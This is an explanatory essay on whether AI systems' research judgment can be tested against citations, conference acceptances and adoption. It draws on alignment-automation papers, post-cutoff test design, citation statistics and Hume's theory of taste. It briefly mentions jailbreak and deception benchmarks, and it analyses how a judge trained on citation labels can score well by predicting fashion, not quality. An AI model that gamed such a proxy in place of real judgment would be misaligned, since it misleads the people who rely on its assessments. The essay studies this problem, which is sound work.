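# Citations, acceptance decisions and adoption as tests of research judgment

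## Testing research judgment by what happened next

Research taste is the ability to judge, before the results are in, which problems, ideas and experiments are worth pursuing. Scientists usually credit it to experienced colleagues whose early hunches tend to prove right. AI systems now do a growing share of research, and their developers have begun to ask whether these systems have research taste too. One way to find out is to show a system several research ideas, ask which will matter, and compare its answers with which ones the field later cited, accepted for publication or adopted.

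Such a test needs an answer key, the set of outcomes used to mark predictions right or wrong (machine-learning papers often call it "ground truth"). Here the key is reception, meaning how a field treated a piece of work. Reception is a proxy, or measurable stand-in, for quality, which means whether an idea is true or works, and matters if so. The part of reception that quality does not explain is fashion, which includes popular topics, prestige, timing, visibility and imitation.

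### Choosing a problem and choosing how to attack it

*TastyBench*, an early attempt to measure research taste in language models, divides it into strategic and tactical taste. Strategic taste concerns what to work on, such as choosing a problem that matters or noticing that an odd result deserves a closer look. Tactical taste concerns how to pursue it, such as designing an experiment that separates two hypotheses and making sense of an ambiguous result. Both save resources, since a system that picks the right experiment learns more from the same computing power.

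A researcher often learns within days that an experiment had a design flaw, but can spend a year on a poorly chosen problem before anyone is sure the choice was poor. Even then, bad luck or clumsy execution may be to blame. Tests that compare judgments with how research was received mostly concern strategic choices, such as which problem to work on, where researchers have the fewest chances to learn from their mistakes.

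*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes judging ideas from proposing them. Judging is much easier to test, because a tester can look up the records of two published papers, but a newly proposed idea has no record until somebody carries it out.

### Why alignment research has few quick checks

The question is pressing in alignment research, which is work on making AI systems act as intended, because many AI companies plan to automate much of it. *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026) argues that technical execution is no longer the main bottleneck there, because AI is rapidly taking it over. On this view, the judgment to turn a vague worry into a precise question and to decide which directions matter remains scarce. If AI systems take over that judgment as well, the field may reach what Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate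 alignment research?*, calls "hand-off", the stage at which people no longer play a meaningful role in ensuring that the research is safe or good. People need some reason to trust a system's view of which alignment research is sound before they rely on it. A system with poor judgment could produce a great deal of competent work on the wrong questions, and supervisors who were unsure of the right questions might not notice.

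In many fields the work itself would expose the problem. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) explains why alignment is different. It distinguishes crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, where experts reliably agree on what counts as success, from fuzzy tasks, where reasonable experts may disagree. Some fuzzy tasks cause no trouble. For example, people can tell whether a photograph shows a bus even if they cannot say exactly how. In others, human judgment is systematically flawed, and the paper includes steering a body of research among these.

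They then compare alignment research with capabilities research, which aims to make AI systems more capable. A capabilities researcher trains a model, runs it on a benchmark (a standard set of test problems), adjusts the training and tries again. The equivalent for an alignment researcher would be to see whether a deployed model takes a harmful action, but nobody can safely put a powerful model in a position to do serious harm just to watch what happens. Researchers therefore measure substitutes, such as answers to honesty tests, the behaviour of weaker models and signals from a model's internal workings, and someone must still judge what these imply about a powerful deployed model.

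Science has often recovered from bad collective judgment through further research. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in a luminiferous aether, a medium that carried light waves, until Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905 led them to abandon it. Bowkis and colleagues use the case to show both how wrong a field can be and how iteration corrects it. They doubt that alignment research can rely on this process, because a mistaken assurance of safety could lead a company to deploy a dangerous system before anyone found the error.

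This does not hold for all alignment research. Carlsmith sorts research by how people can evaluate it. In "number-go-up" work, they ask whether a metric improved. In normal science, they have experiments, testable predictions and mathematics. In conceptual research, they mostly have to think about it, as in philosophy or futurism, where people have a weaker record of reaching agreement. Research can take a lot of hard thinking and still fall outside the conceptual category. Carlsmith's example, in the comment thread on *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is relativity, a great conceptual breakthrough that physicists could check by its predictions. Carlsmith counts a good deal of alignment research as normal science and is fairly optimistic about evaluating it. Anthropic, an AI company, likewise points to public benchmarks for particular failures, such as MASK for deception and HarmBench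 for jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to drop its safeguards).

A benchmark for deception can show that a training method reduced deception on that benchmark, but not whether the method will still work on much more capable systems or whether the effort should have gone into another problem. Answering those questions requires strategic taste. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) makes a similar point about AI safety proposals, and uses the preferences of experienced researchers as its answer key.

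Later events offer another way to test research judgment, at least in principle. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing an AI system on completed research problems whose results came out too late for the system to have learned them. Clymer, in *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do*, proposes excluding everything after 2020 from a system's training data, then checking whether it makes superhuman forecasts and discovers the key results from later years.

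### How a post-cutoff test works

A model's training cutoff is the date its training data ends. A post-cutoff test uses questions whose answers became known only after that date. An example with two invented ideas shows how such a test works.

Suppose two teams propose ways to catch a language model lying. Idea A is to train a small classifier on the model's internal activity to flag false statements. Idea B is to ask the model the same question in many wordings and flag answers that contradict each other. Both teams post papers in March 2026, and the model whose research judgment is being tested has a training cutoff in February.

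The tester first gives the judge a description of each idea and nothing that appeared after the chosen date. If the judge can search the literature, the search covers only papers from before that date. The description should also leave out the results, so *TastyBench* has a language model rewrite each abstract as a statement of the core idea, without the findings. Tong and colleagues show their judge unedited titles and abstracts. Abstracts usually report results, so their test is closer to judging finished work than to judging an idea in advance.

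Next the tester asks the judge for a prediction, such as which paper will have more citations a year after publication. Language models sometimes favour whichever option comes first, so Tong and colleagues present each pair in both orders and give credit only if the judge picks the right paper both times. A judge that guessed at random each time would score 25 per cent on average, and one that always chose the first paper would score zero.

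The horizon is the time between a paper's publication and the date when the tester records the outcome, here twelve months. Suppose that in March 2027 paper A has 40 citations and paper B has 15. A is then the correct answer in the answer key, and a judge that chose A gets the point. Over many such pairs, the tester reports pairwise accuracy, the share in which the judge picked the paper ranked higher in the key.

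Tong and colleagues formalize this by defining a paper's potential impact as the expected total number of citations it will receive over all future years. Of two papers matched by field and date, the correct choice is the one with the greater potential impact, and a judge's ability is the share of pairs it is expected to get right. Potential impact can't be observed directly, so in practice they use the citations that papers have already received. *TastyBench* instead fits a straight line to each paper's citations over its first 15 months and ranks papers by the slope, which it calls citation velocity.

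### Why the outcome must come after the training cutoff

Testing a model on papers from 2019 avoids the wait for outcomes, but the model may have read about what followed, so a correct answer could be a memory. Telling it to answer as if it were 2019 does not reliably suppress that knowledge. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026), a study of this problem in economic forecasting, cites work by Lopez-Lira and colleagues in which models recalled past economic data even when told to respect a historical boundary. It also cites Gao and colleagues, who gave a model only a firm, its stock ticker and a date. The probability that the model gave any answer other than "unknown" fell sharply once the date passed its cutoff. *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (2026) measures this leakage using pretended cutoffs 1, 14 and 30 days from the event, and counts a response as leaked if it gives the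 later fact despite the instruction.

Even a genuine cutoff date does not fully establish what a model was trained on. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) points out that a developer's stated cutoff is not a list of every document in the training data. The paper compared periods that GPT-4.1's training data might have covered with later ones. The success rates were 0.744 for the earlier periods and 0.728 for the later ones, a difference far too small, given the uncertainty, to show whether memory had helped. The periods also differed in their number of papers and perhaps in the difficulty of their topics.

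To check whether five models already knew of papers published after its chosen date, *IdeaScientist* (2026) asked each model about ten of them, and none recognised any. This is somewhat reassuring, but the paper doesn't treat it as proof that the models had never seen the material, because researchers can restrict a search tool by date but can't fully control what a model's parameters already contain. *IdeaTaste* (2026) has an answer key covering January to August 2026. Four of its six models came out that year and may have seen part of the key, so for comparison it adds two older models whose training data end before 2026.

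People most want to test the newest models, but these leave the least time for outcomes to develop. In December 2026, a model whose training data end in January of that year can be tested on at most eleven months of later outcomes. Testing an older model allows a longer horizon, but the results describe a system that few people still use.

### Citations, acceptance and adoption

Tests of research judgment most often check it against citations. A paper lists the earlier work it draws on as references, and databases count the references to each paper. Tong and colleagues call this count a community verdict that emerges from researchers' long-term interactions.

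Acceptance decisions arrive sooner than citations. Authors submit a paper to a journal or, more often in machine learning, to a conference, where a few reviewers read and score it before the organisers accept or reject it. Some conferences, including the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), publish the scores along with the decisions. Tong and colleagues took 611 pairs of papers submitted to ICLR between 2017 and 2026, where the two papers in each pair had different review scores.

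An idea is adopted when other people use the method, build it into software or move their own research towards the question. Adoption has no single official count, so test builders have to choose an indirect measure. *IdeaTaste* compares the ideas that AI systems propose from literature up to the end of 2025 with the papers that researchers wrote in 2026, using those papers as a reference for where research actually went.

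Citations, acceptance decisions and adoption attract test builders because the records are plentiful, largely public and cheap to collect. From 2.1 million papers, Tong and colleagues assembled 720,341 pairs with citation labels. Baig and colleagues, whose labels required experienced researchers' time, ended with 92. *TastyBench* presents citation velocity as appealing partly because it needs no experts, but also calls it a flawed measure that may partly reflect authors' prestige or access to computing power. Test builders can avoid relying on reception by using experimental outcomes, as *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) does with benchmark results, but only for ideas that a benchmark can score.

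### The defence of community verdicts

Tong and colleagues draw on the philosophy of art for a better reason than convenience to trust an answer key. In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), Hume asked how one person's taste could be better than another's if beauty exists only in the mind. He answered that some people judge better because they combine good sense and delicate perception with practice, wide comparison and freedom from prejudice, and that the joint verdict of such judges is "the true standard of taste and beauty". Tong and colleagues also cite Kant, who described taste in *The Critique of Judgement* as a *sensus communis*, a shared sense that takes account of how everyone else might judge.

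This argument is a serious one when applied to research. No formula gives the value of an idea in advance. Practising researchers who have compared many ideas are best placed to recognise it, and they back their opinions with their own time when they build on somebody's work. Combining thousands of their choices should cancel out many individual quirks. If their joint verdict is the only standard available, then good taste is the ability to predict that verdict, and anyone who objects that reception falls short of "real" quality is appealing to a standard that nobody can consult.

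Hume's own text makes the argument harder to use. He meant the verdict of rare, unprejudiced critics, whereas a citation count includes everyone who cites, for any reason. He also thought that a poor poet may enjoy a vogue, but that admiration lasting across ages and countries, like that for Homer after two thousand years, shows real merit. Fifteen months is little time for a vogue to fade. He did not expect learned opinion to be steadier than literary taste, because he thought that theories of philosophy and theology had proved more subject to "chance and fashion" than poetry.

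Kant gives even less support. Under his *sensus communis*, a person weighs a judgment against the possible judgments of others more than their actual ones. He also denied that the validity of taste rests on a collection of votes, and a citation count is about the closest thing science has to one. In his example, a young poet keeps believing in his poem against the opinion of the public and his friends, and rightly gives up that belief only later, when practice has sharpened his own judgment.

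The larger difficulty is that Hume was writing about beauty. He held that a sentiment refers to nothing beyond itself, whereas among a thousand opinions on a matter of fact exactly one is true. Most research ideas are at least partly matters of fact. A method for detecting lies works or fails whatever the field thinks of it, so the verdict of qualified judges is evidence of its quality but does not determine it. Hume tells a story from *Don Quixote* that fits this case. Two men taste wine from a cask. One says it is good apart from a hint of leather, the other apart from a hint of iron. The company laughs at both until someone empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong. Hume adds that their palates would have been just as fine if nobody had emptied the cask, but harder to vindicate.

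For the two invented papers, a year of citations measures what other researchers thought of them during that year. The judge that picked idea A may have done so because reading a model's internal activity was the sounder way to catch a lie, or equally because such classifiers were popular that spring. It gets the same point either way, and keeps it even if another team shows in 2029 that the classifier had only learned to react to certain phrasings. A high score on such a test could therefore reflect good judgment or skill at predicting fashion.

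## What a score against a proxy says about judgment

Suppose a system picks the more cited of two papers in 83 pairs out of 100, about the score that the best judge trained by Tong and colleagues reached on papers from 2025. Users can't tell from this score alone how often the system picked the higher-quality paper, because that also depends on how often the more cited paper is the better one and on which pairs the system and the citation counts disagree about.

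### From agreement with citations to agreement with quality

Let *a* be the share of pairs in which the judge agrees with the proxy, here 0.83, and *p* the share in which the proxy agrees with quality. Suppose *p* is 0.60, so the more cited paper is better in 60 of 100 pairs. This value is illustrative. Estimating *p* would require evidence on whether highly cited work holds up.

The judge picks the better paper when it agrees with a correct answer key or disagrees with a wrong one, since each pair has only two papers. In this example, it disagrees with the key in 17 pairs. At best, all 17 are among the 40 pairs where the key is wrong, and the judge picks the better paper 60 + 17 = 77 times. At worst, all 17 are among the 60 pairs where the key is right, and it picks the better paper only 60 − 17 = 43 times. If the disagreements are spread across the two groups in proportion to their sizes,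 the key is right in about 10 of them and wrong in about 7, so the judge picks the better paper about 60 − 10 + 7 = 57 times.

To get the general rule, let *x* be the share of pairs in which the key is right and the judge agrees with it. The share in which the key is wrong and the judge disagrees with it is then 1 − *a* − *p* + *x*. Adding the two gives the judge's agreement with quality, 1 − *a* − *p* + 2*x*. Since *x* can't exceed the smaller of *a* and *p*, this agreement is at most 1 − |*a* − *p*|. Since *x* can't be less than *a* + *p* − 1, it is at least *a* + *p* − 1 whenever that is positive. If the judge's errors in predicting the key are independent of the key's errors about quality, *x* equals *ap*, and the agreement is *ap* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *p*).

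For a judge that scores 0.83, other values of *p* give these results:

| How often the key is right (*p*) | Lowest possible agreement with quality | Agreement if the errors are independent | Highest possible agreement with quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.93 |

Medical researchers face the same problem when they compare a new diagnostic test with an older reference test that also makes mistakes. In *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests*, Obradović (2022) derives the narrowest possible limits on the new test's true performance. In one example, the new test agrees with the reference 90 per cent of the time and the reference is 90 per cent accurate. The new test's true accuracy could be anything from 80 to 100 per cent, the same range the formula above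 gives. The new test might therefore be better than the reference, but a conventional study can never show this because it treats the reference as perfect.

### How a perfect judge can lose

A judge that always picked the better paper would agree with the key exactly when the key was right. With *p* at 0.60, it would score 0.60 and rank well below the judge that scored 0.83, even if that judge had learned only to predict fashion. Any predictor of fashion that scored above *p* would also outrank the perfect judge.

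A judge that scores above *p* must share some of the key's mistakes. The key is right in only 60 pairs, so at least 23 of the judge's 83 points must come from pairs where the key is wrong and the judge agrees with it. Training can encourage this. Tong and colleagues give their judge a reward of 1 when its answer matches the citation label and 0 when it doesn't, so the judge gets the same reward for matching a wrong label as for matching a correct one.

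Covid-19 tests show how two measures can share errors. Studies checked rapid antigen tests against laboratory PCR tests, typically using swabs from the same part of the body. If there was no virus at that spot, both tests could miss the infection, and the study would count the antigen result as correct. In the study behind one antigen test's emergency authorization in the United States, the test appeared to miss 15.4 per cent of infections. Obradović calculates that if PCR detected 90 per cent of infections and gave no false positives, the antigen test missed between 20 and 23.9 per cent.

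A test can look much more accurate than it is if it shares errors with the reference it is scored against. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a hypothetical example in which a test that detects 80 per cent of cases appears to detect 96 per cent, because its results and the reference's are correlated among patients with the disease. An AI judge and a busy researcher may also share errors, because a paper that oversells a weak method can mislead both if they rely on its title and abstract.

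### When errors in the answer key do no harm

A large enough sample averages out the key's errors if they are unrelated to the judge's mistakes about quality. Let *q* be the share of pairs in which the judge picks the better paper, and *p* the share in which the key does. The judge agrees with the key when both are right or both are wrong, so its expected score is *qp* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*). This rises with *q* as long as *p* is above one half, so better judges get better scores even though the key is often wrong.

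An imperfect proxy shrinks the differences between judges' scores. With *p* at 0.60, a judge that is right about quality 90 per cent of the time scores 0.58, and one that is right 70 per cent of the time scores 0.54. To separate the two judges by two standard errors, a tester would need roughly 1,200 pairs for each, compared with about 30 if the proxy were perfect. Citation databases can easily supply that many.

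*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) gives this reply some support. It estimated that an average of at least 3.3 per cent of labels were wrong across ten widely used test sets, and correcting or removing those labels left the ranking of models unchanged. But that error rate is far below the 40 per cent in the example.

*Classification with imperfect training labels* (2018) gives a theoretical bound on a classifier's excess error, which is how much worse it does than the best possible classifier. Under certain conditions on the label errors, excess error on the true labels is at most a fixed multiple of excess error on the faulty ones, and the multiple is the same for every classifier. A system that predicted the faulty labels almost as well as possible would therefore also do well on the true ones. No such bound can cover a kind of pair for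 which the key is usually wrong, because the best predictor of the key would then usually be wrong about quality too.

The table's formula describes a judge that tracks the key and departs from it for reasons unrelated to quality, whereas the reply depends on a judge that tracks quality and makes mistakes unrelated to the key's. The second judge's expected score is at most *p*, so if *p* is 0.60, a score of 0.83 over many pairs rules it out. If *p* were 0.90, the same score would fit a judge that was right about quality 91 per cent of the time.

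Pure luck, such as a paper appearing in a week when few people were reading, is the harmless kind of error. It limits the score any judge could expect (the noise ceiling, which also applies to peer review), but it favours no judge over another. Popular topics and confident abstracts are more troublesome because the judge can see them too. Tong and colleagues remove some shared influences by pairing papers from the same field and period, but they acknowledge that citation bias remains.

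Testers can't easily correct for shared errors. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* tried several standard corrections on simulated medical data, and all of them performed poorly when the test's errors were correlated with the reference's. Testers can at least check whether the judge beats a crude predictor based only on popularity.

### Predicting what others will pick

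A judge asked to predict the field's opinion is more likely to share the field's errors. Tong and colleagues ask their judge which paper has the higher citation count, and in a sample of its reasoning it considers "citation momentum" as well as the topic's relevance.

In *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936), Keynes described a newspaper competition with a similar task. Readers chose the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs, and the prize went to whoever came closest to the average preferences of all the competitors. A competitor who wanted to win would ignore their own taste and guess everyone else's. Since the others would do the same, everyone would end up guessing what average opinion expected average opinion to be.

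Keynes used the competition to explain stock markets. He distinguished forecasting what an asset will yield over its whole life, which he called "enterprise", from forecasting the psychology of the market, which he called "speculation". He argued that an investor who thinks a share is worth 30 would be unwise to pay 25 for it if the market will value it at 20 in three months. Likewise, a judge that could foresee that the classifier in the invented paper A will fail should still choose that paper, because it will have more citations when the tester counts them.

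Unlike the competitors in Keynes's beauty contest, an AI judge doesn't affect the result by guessing. But researchers may choose topics partly by guessing what their colleagues will take up, and if they do, citation counts already reflect some of that guessing.

Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, modeled the contest mathematically. Each player wants to be close to the truth and close to the other players, and a number *r* between 0 and 1 sets how much closeness to the others counts. If the truth is common knowledge, everyone chooses it and the two aims don't conflict. Otherwise, each player combines a public signal with their own private signal.

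If the public signal has precision α and the private signal has precision β, a player who cared only about the truth would give the private signal a weight of β/(α + β). In the model's equilibrium, players give it only β(1 − *r*)/(α + β(1 − *r*)). If both signals are equally precise and *r* is one half, the private signal's weight falls from a half to a third. Although the players are rational, they rely too heavily on the public signal, so an error in it does more damage. In research, the public signal might be a famous laboratory's announcement, and the private signal a reader's own check of the method.

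Sometimes, though, people forecast almost as accurately when rewarded for predicting opinion as when rewarded for accuracy. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) asked 1,284 people to forecast ten short-term outcomes, including Covid-19 cases, oil prices and the weather. One group could win prizes for accuracy, and another for matching the forecasts of a panel of "superforecasters", people who had excelled in an earlier forecasting tournament. A control group had no incentive to be accurate. On the main measure, a standardized error where lower is better, the medians were −0.53 for the accuracy group, −0.52 for the matching group and −0.34 for the control group. On a second measure, which used each person's full range of estimates, the accuracy group did slightly better than the matching group.

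The result depended on whose opinions people were predicting. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) points out that participants were predicting the opinions of proven forecasters, not one another's. These superforecasters were also competing for accuracy, and their median error was −0.87. Citation counts involve no comparable screening of the people who cite papers.

Even a panel of good forecasters can have an incentive to ignore evidence. Karger and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who will score better by ignoring an untranslated article she has read, because the others are unlikely to find it. They recommend large teams that share information, because if each of 50 people has a 10 per cent chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5 per cent. A researcher who is the first to notice a flaw in a popular method is in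 the same position. Good research judgment is most valuable in such cases, but a test based on a year's citations would penalise the researcher for using it unless enough colleagues noticed the flaw within the year.

### Ideas that never became papers

Citations can only compare work that people have seen. Tong and colleagues took their pairs from papers on arXiv, an online repository. Somebody had thought each idea worth trying, got something to report and decided to write it up. Their data leave out ideas that failed in the first week and were never written up, and ideas that a supervisor talked a student out of. Much of research taste lies in avoiding such ideas, and a test on published papers can't show whether a judge would avoid them. Lee (2026), in *Critically Engaged Pragmatism*, describes a further filter. There is evidence that journals prefer statistically significant results,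 which encourages authors to report selectively.

Selection can also distort comparisons among the papers that remain. Suppose half of 100 ideas are good and half are bad, and half of each group is fashionable, so fashion is unrelated to quality. If researchers write up every idea except the 25 that are both bad and unfashionable, all 25 unfashionable papers will be good, but only 25 of the 50 fashionable ones will be. If citations follow fashion, then whenever a fashionable paper is compared with an unfashionable one, the more cited paper is worse half the time and equally good the other half. Real selection is less extreme, but because of it, *p* among published papers may differ from *p* among the ideas a researcher is still choosing between.

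The choice of pairs also affects what a score shows about judgment. Tong and colleagues use pairs in which one paper has significantly more citations than the other, but researchers deciding what to do next will often face closer calls.

### From one use to another

People can run into these problems when they use a measure for something other than its original purpose. Lee calls one version of this mistake "inference by false ascent", a term from earlier philosophy of science. Somebody builds a measure for a specific purpose, others describe it more abstractly, and the abstract description then seems to justify new uses for which the measure is unreliable. For example, the journal impact factor began as a way to help librarians decide which journals to buy. Some people came to treat it as a measure of "scientific impact", and then used it to judge individual articles and their authors.

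Lee's main example is a set of machine-learning models that predicted whether studies would replicate, with accuracies between 0.65 and 0.78. The models were trained on each replication team's judgment of whether the study had replicated, which usually meant a statistically significant result in the same direction as the original. By that standard, 39 per cent of the studies in the source of the training data replicated. When researchers instead combined the original and new data, 68 per cent showed a significant effect in the original direction. Lee argues that the combined data are a better guide to how much confidence to place in a claim. The models' developers nevertheless described them as predicting "replicability" and suggested using them to improve confidence in findings.

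Lee argues that AI tools for evaluating science are prone to this mistake because people disagree about how to measure qualities such as rigour, software is easy to move from one task to another, and developers need so much data that they may choose the most plentiful labels over the most suitable ones. But Lee also notes that reusing a measure is not a fallacy if the measure is also reliable for the new purpose.

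Tong and colleagues similarly describe expected citations as "potential impact" and then as part of "scientific taste". They also used their judge to train a second model to propose research ideas, rewarding the ideas that the judge preferred. Three other language models then compared ideas from the larger version of this second model with ideas from the same model before this training, and by majority vote preferred the new ideas 81.5 per cent of the time. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has carried out these ideas, so the result may not reflect their real potential. It therefore does not establish whether a judge trained on finished papers is reliable for untried ideas.

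Hullman (2026), in *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, proposes that developers of AI review tools state how each signal bears on quality, under what assumptions, and how it should affect a particular decision. Using predicted citations is easy to justify for a researcher who wants to know which new papers colleagues will soon be discussing. If a safety team is using them to decide which lie-detection method to spend a year developing, the developer would need to show that citations track whether such methods work, including methods nobody has tried.

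## How citation counts accumulate

For the invented paper A to have 40 citations in March 2027, 40 teams had to come across it, cite it in something they were writing and release that work within twelve months. Most of them were probably already working on lie detection, or something close to it, when paper A appeared. A researcher who read it and dropped another project to start a new one might have nothing to release by March 2027. First-year citations are therefore likely to come mostly from people whose plans the paper barely changed.

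### Why authors cite

In *The Matthew Effect in Science, II*, the sociologist Robert Merton (1988) argues that scientists give their findings away by publishing them, and that anyone who uses the findings owes them a citation in return. A citation also tells readers where to check a claim. On this account, a citation count roughly measures how much other researchers have used a piece of work.

Other sociologists think authors cite mainly to persuade, since a reference to a famous paper makes an argument look better supported. Authors also cite work to attack it. If another team exposes the flaw in paper A's classifier in 2029, its paper will add one to A's count. Some authors copy standard references from someone else's list out of habit. Some influence is never counted, because an idea can become so familiar that people use it without citing anyone. Merton calls this "obliteration by incorporation".

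Bornmann and Daniel (2008), in *What do citation counts measure?*, reviewed the research on these motives and found much of it weak, with widely varying designs and results that were hard to replicate. But they cite evidence that the motives are not varied or random enough to make citations an unreliable measure of impact. Impact measured this way may still involve little intellectual influence. Teplitskiy and colleagues surveyed about 9,000 academics in 15 fields and found that more than half of the cited papers had only a minor or very minor influence on the work that cited them.

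Individual quirks cancel out in a large count only if authors decide independently whether to cite, and authors can see what others have cited.

### How citations bring more citations

Cumulative advantage means that a paper's existing citations attract more citations. Readers find papers through the reference lists of other papers, so each new citation gives them another way to find the cited paper. The physicists Krapivsky and Redner modelled this by having each new paper copy some of its references from earlier papers.

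The historian of science Derek de Solla Price showed how much inequality such a process can produce on its own. In *A General Theory of Bibliometric and Other Cumulative Advantage Processes* (1976), he imagined a row of urns, each with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball from the first urn. If the ball is red, the draw counts as a success, and the person puts it back with another red ball and draws again. If it is black, that urn's turn ends. The chance of success is 1/2 on the first draw, 2/3 after one success, and (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) after *n* successes.

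With *N* urns, the expected number that reach at least *n* successes is *N*/(*n* + 1). Of 1,000 urns, about 500 will have no successes, 100 will have nine or more, and 10 will have 99 or more. Someone who saw only the final scores might conclude that those ten urns were exceptional, although all 1,000 started identical.

Real citation counts are about as lopsided as this, but that doesn't prove that cumulative advantage is responsible. A few papers might be far better than the rest. The counts alone aren't enough to tell, because nobody can rerun 2026 to see whether the same papers would be cited most.

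### The same songs in eight worlds

Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, used pop music to observe the same market develop several times. They set up a website with 48 songs by unknown bands and recruited 14,341 participants, mostly through a site popular with teenagers. Participants could listen to, rate and download the songs. Some saw only the names of the bands and songs, while the rest also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song.

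The researchers randomly assigned the participants who saw download counts to eight "worlds". Every song started with zero downloads in each world, and participants saw only the counts from their own. If quality alone determined success, the eight charts should have differed only slightly, by chance.

A song's market share varied more between worlds than between random halves of the group that chose without seeing download counts. Downloads were also more unequal in all eight worlds than in that group. In the first experiment, the website showed the songs in a randomly arranged grid. In the second, it listed them by popularity, which made the counts harder to ignore, and both inequality and unpredictability increased.

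The researchers defined a song's quality as its popularity among people who chose without seeing the counts. By that measure, the best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible. The experiment therefore shows how much success can differ from people's independent preferences, but not whether those preferences were any good.

*Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 participants, inverted the chart so that the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. For most songs the false popularity became real over time, but the market's overall ranking did not stay inverted.

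Researchers have a reason to be more careful than people downloading free songs, since building on a method that doesn't work can waste months. But Salganik and colleagues expect social influence to be much stronger in real cultural markets, which have critics and marketing, than it was on their website. If citations behave even partly like downloads, some pairs of papers would swap places in a rerun of history. No judge could predict which paper in such a pair would get more citations, and this contributes to the noise ceiling. A judge given the first few weeks of citations would do better, but only because those citations show which papers got ahead early.

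### A formula for citation histories

Price's urns never go out of date, whereas most papers do. Wang, Song and Barabási (2013), in *Quantifying Long-Term Scientific Impact*, combine cumulative advantage with two other ingredients. One is ageing, as later work absorbs a paper's ideas and its novelty fades. The other, which they call fitness, stands for differences between papers in perceived novelty and importance. The model gives the number of citations a paper has received by time *t* after publication:

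*c*(*t*) = *m* × (exp[λ × Φ((ln *t* − μ)/σ)] − 1)

Here *m* is the average number of references in a new paper, which they set at 30 for every paper. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and here tracks how far a paper has moved through its active life. The other three numbers belong to the individual paper:

- λ is its relative fitness, and a higher value means more citations in the end.
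- μ is its immediacy, which despite the name is higher for slower papers. The time a paper takes to collect the bulk of its citations is roughly exp(μ).
- σ is its longevity, and a higher value spreads the citations over a longer period.

For one physics paper, Wang, Song and Barabási estimated λ at 2.87, μ at 7.38 and σ at 1.2. With *t* in days, exp(7.38) is about 1,600 days, or 4.4 years. The calculation of the count after one year starts with the logarithm of 365, which is 5.90. Subtracting 7.38 and dividing by 1.2 gives −1.23, and Φ at that point is 0.109. Multiplying by 2.87 gives 0.312, and the exponential of that is 1.366. Subtracting 1 and multiplying by 30 gives about 11 citations.

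The table compares this paper with a hypothetical one that has lower fitness but gathers citations sooner (λ = 2, μ = 6, σ = 1.2).

| Time since publication | Physics paper | Faster rival |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 11 | 46 |
| 2 years | 33 | 89 |
| 5 years | 113 | 150 |
| 10 years | 231 | 177 |
| Lifetime total | 499 | 192 |

If the answer key were based on citations from the first year, or even the first five years, the rival would count as the correct choice. In this model, the lifetime total is *m*(exp(λ) − 1), which depends only on fitness, so speed affects only when the citations arrive.

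The formula describes ordinary papers well. Wang, Song and Barabási fitted it to the first five years of citations to 1960s papers from the *Physical Review* journals. For 93.5 per cent of the papers, the citation count 30 years after publication fell within the predicted range. Guo and Suo (2014), in *Comment on "Quantifying Long-term Scientific Impact"*, allege that the three made a mistake in solving the model. But a formula can fit the data even if its derivation is faulty, and *Long-term Scientific Impact Revisited* (2021) found that this one predicted long-term citations remarkably well for two of the classes of papers it studied.

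Wang, Song and Barabási estimated a paper's "fitness" from its citations, without checking whether its results were correct or its method worked. They explain that they treat fitness as the community's response to a paper precisely to avoid having to assess its intrinsic value. A paper could have high fitness because its idea was right, or because its author was famous and its topic popular. The model's success shows that a paper's early citations help to predict its later ones, but not that either set tracks quality. Even so, they elsewhere describe fitness as capturing a paper's "importance relative to other papers", which is the kind of step up in abstraction that Lee warns about.

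### What else raises a count

As early as 1972, Eugene Garfield, who pioneered citation indexing, associated citation scores with many variables besides scientific merit, according to *A Fitness Model for Scholarly Impact Analysis* (2012).

The size of a field affects how many citations its most cited papers can receive, but not the average if that size is stable. Suppose a field produces 1,000 papers a year, each citing 30 other papers in the field. If the field stays the same size, the average paper will eventually receive 30 citations, and the same would be true of a field with only 100 papers a year. But a paper that everybody cites can gain 1,000 citations a year in the larger field and only 100 in the smaller one. The average rises when reference lists get longer. It also rises when a field is growing, because there are then more new papers to cite each old one.

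Papers in prominent journals find readers early. Wang, Song and Barabási compared papers of similar fitness in *Cell*, *PNAS* and *Physical Review B*, three journals with very different average citation rates. In the first few years the *Cell* papers were slightly ahead and the *Physical Review B* papers behind, but by year 20 their citation totals had largely converged. This suggests that venue matters most in the early years. However, the convergence is at least partly a product of the method, because the researchers estimated the fitness of each paper from its citations.

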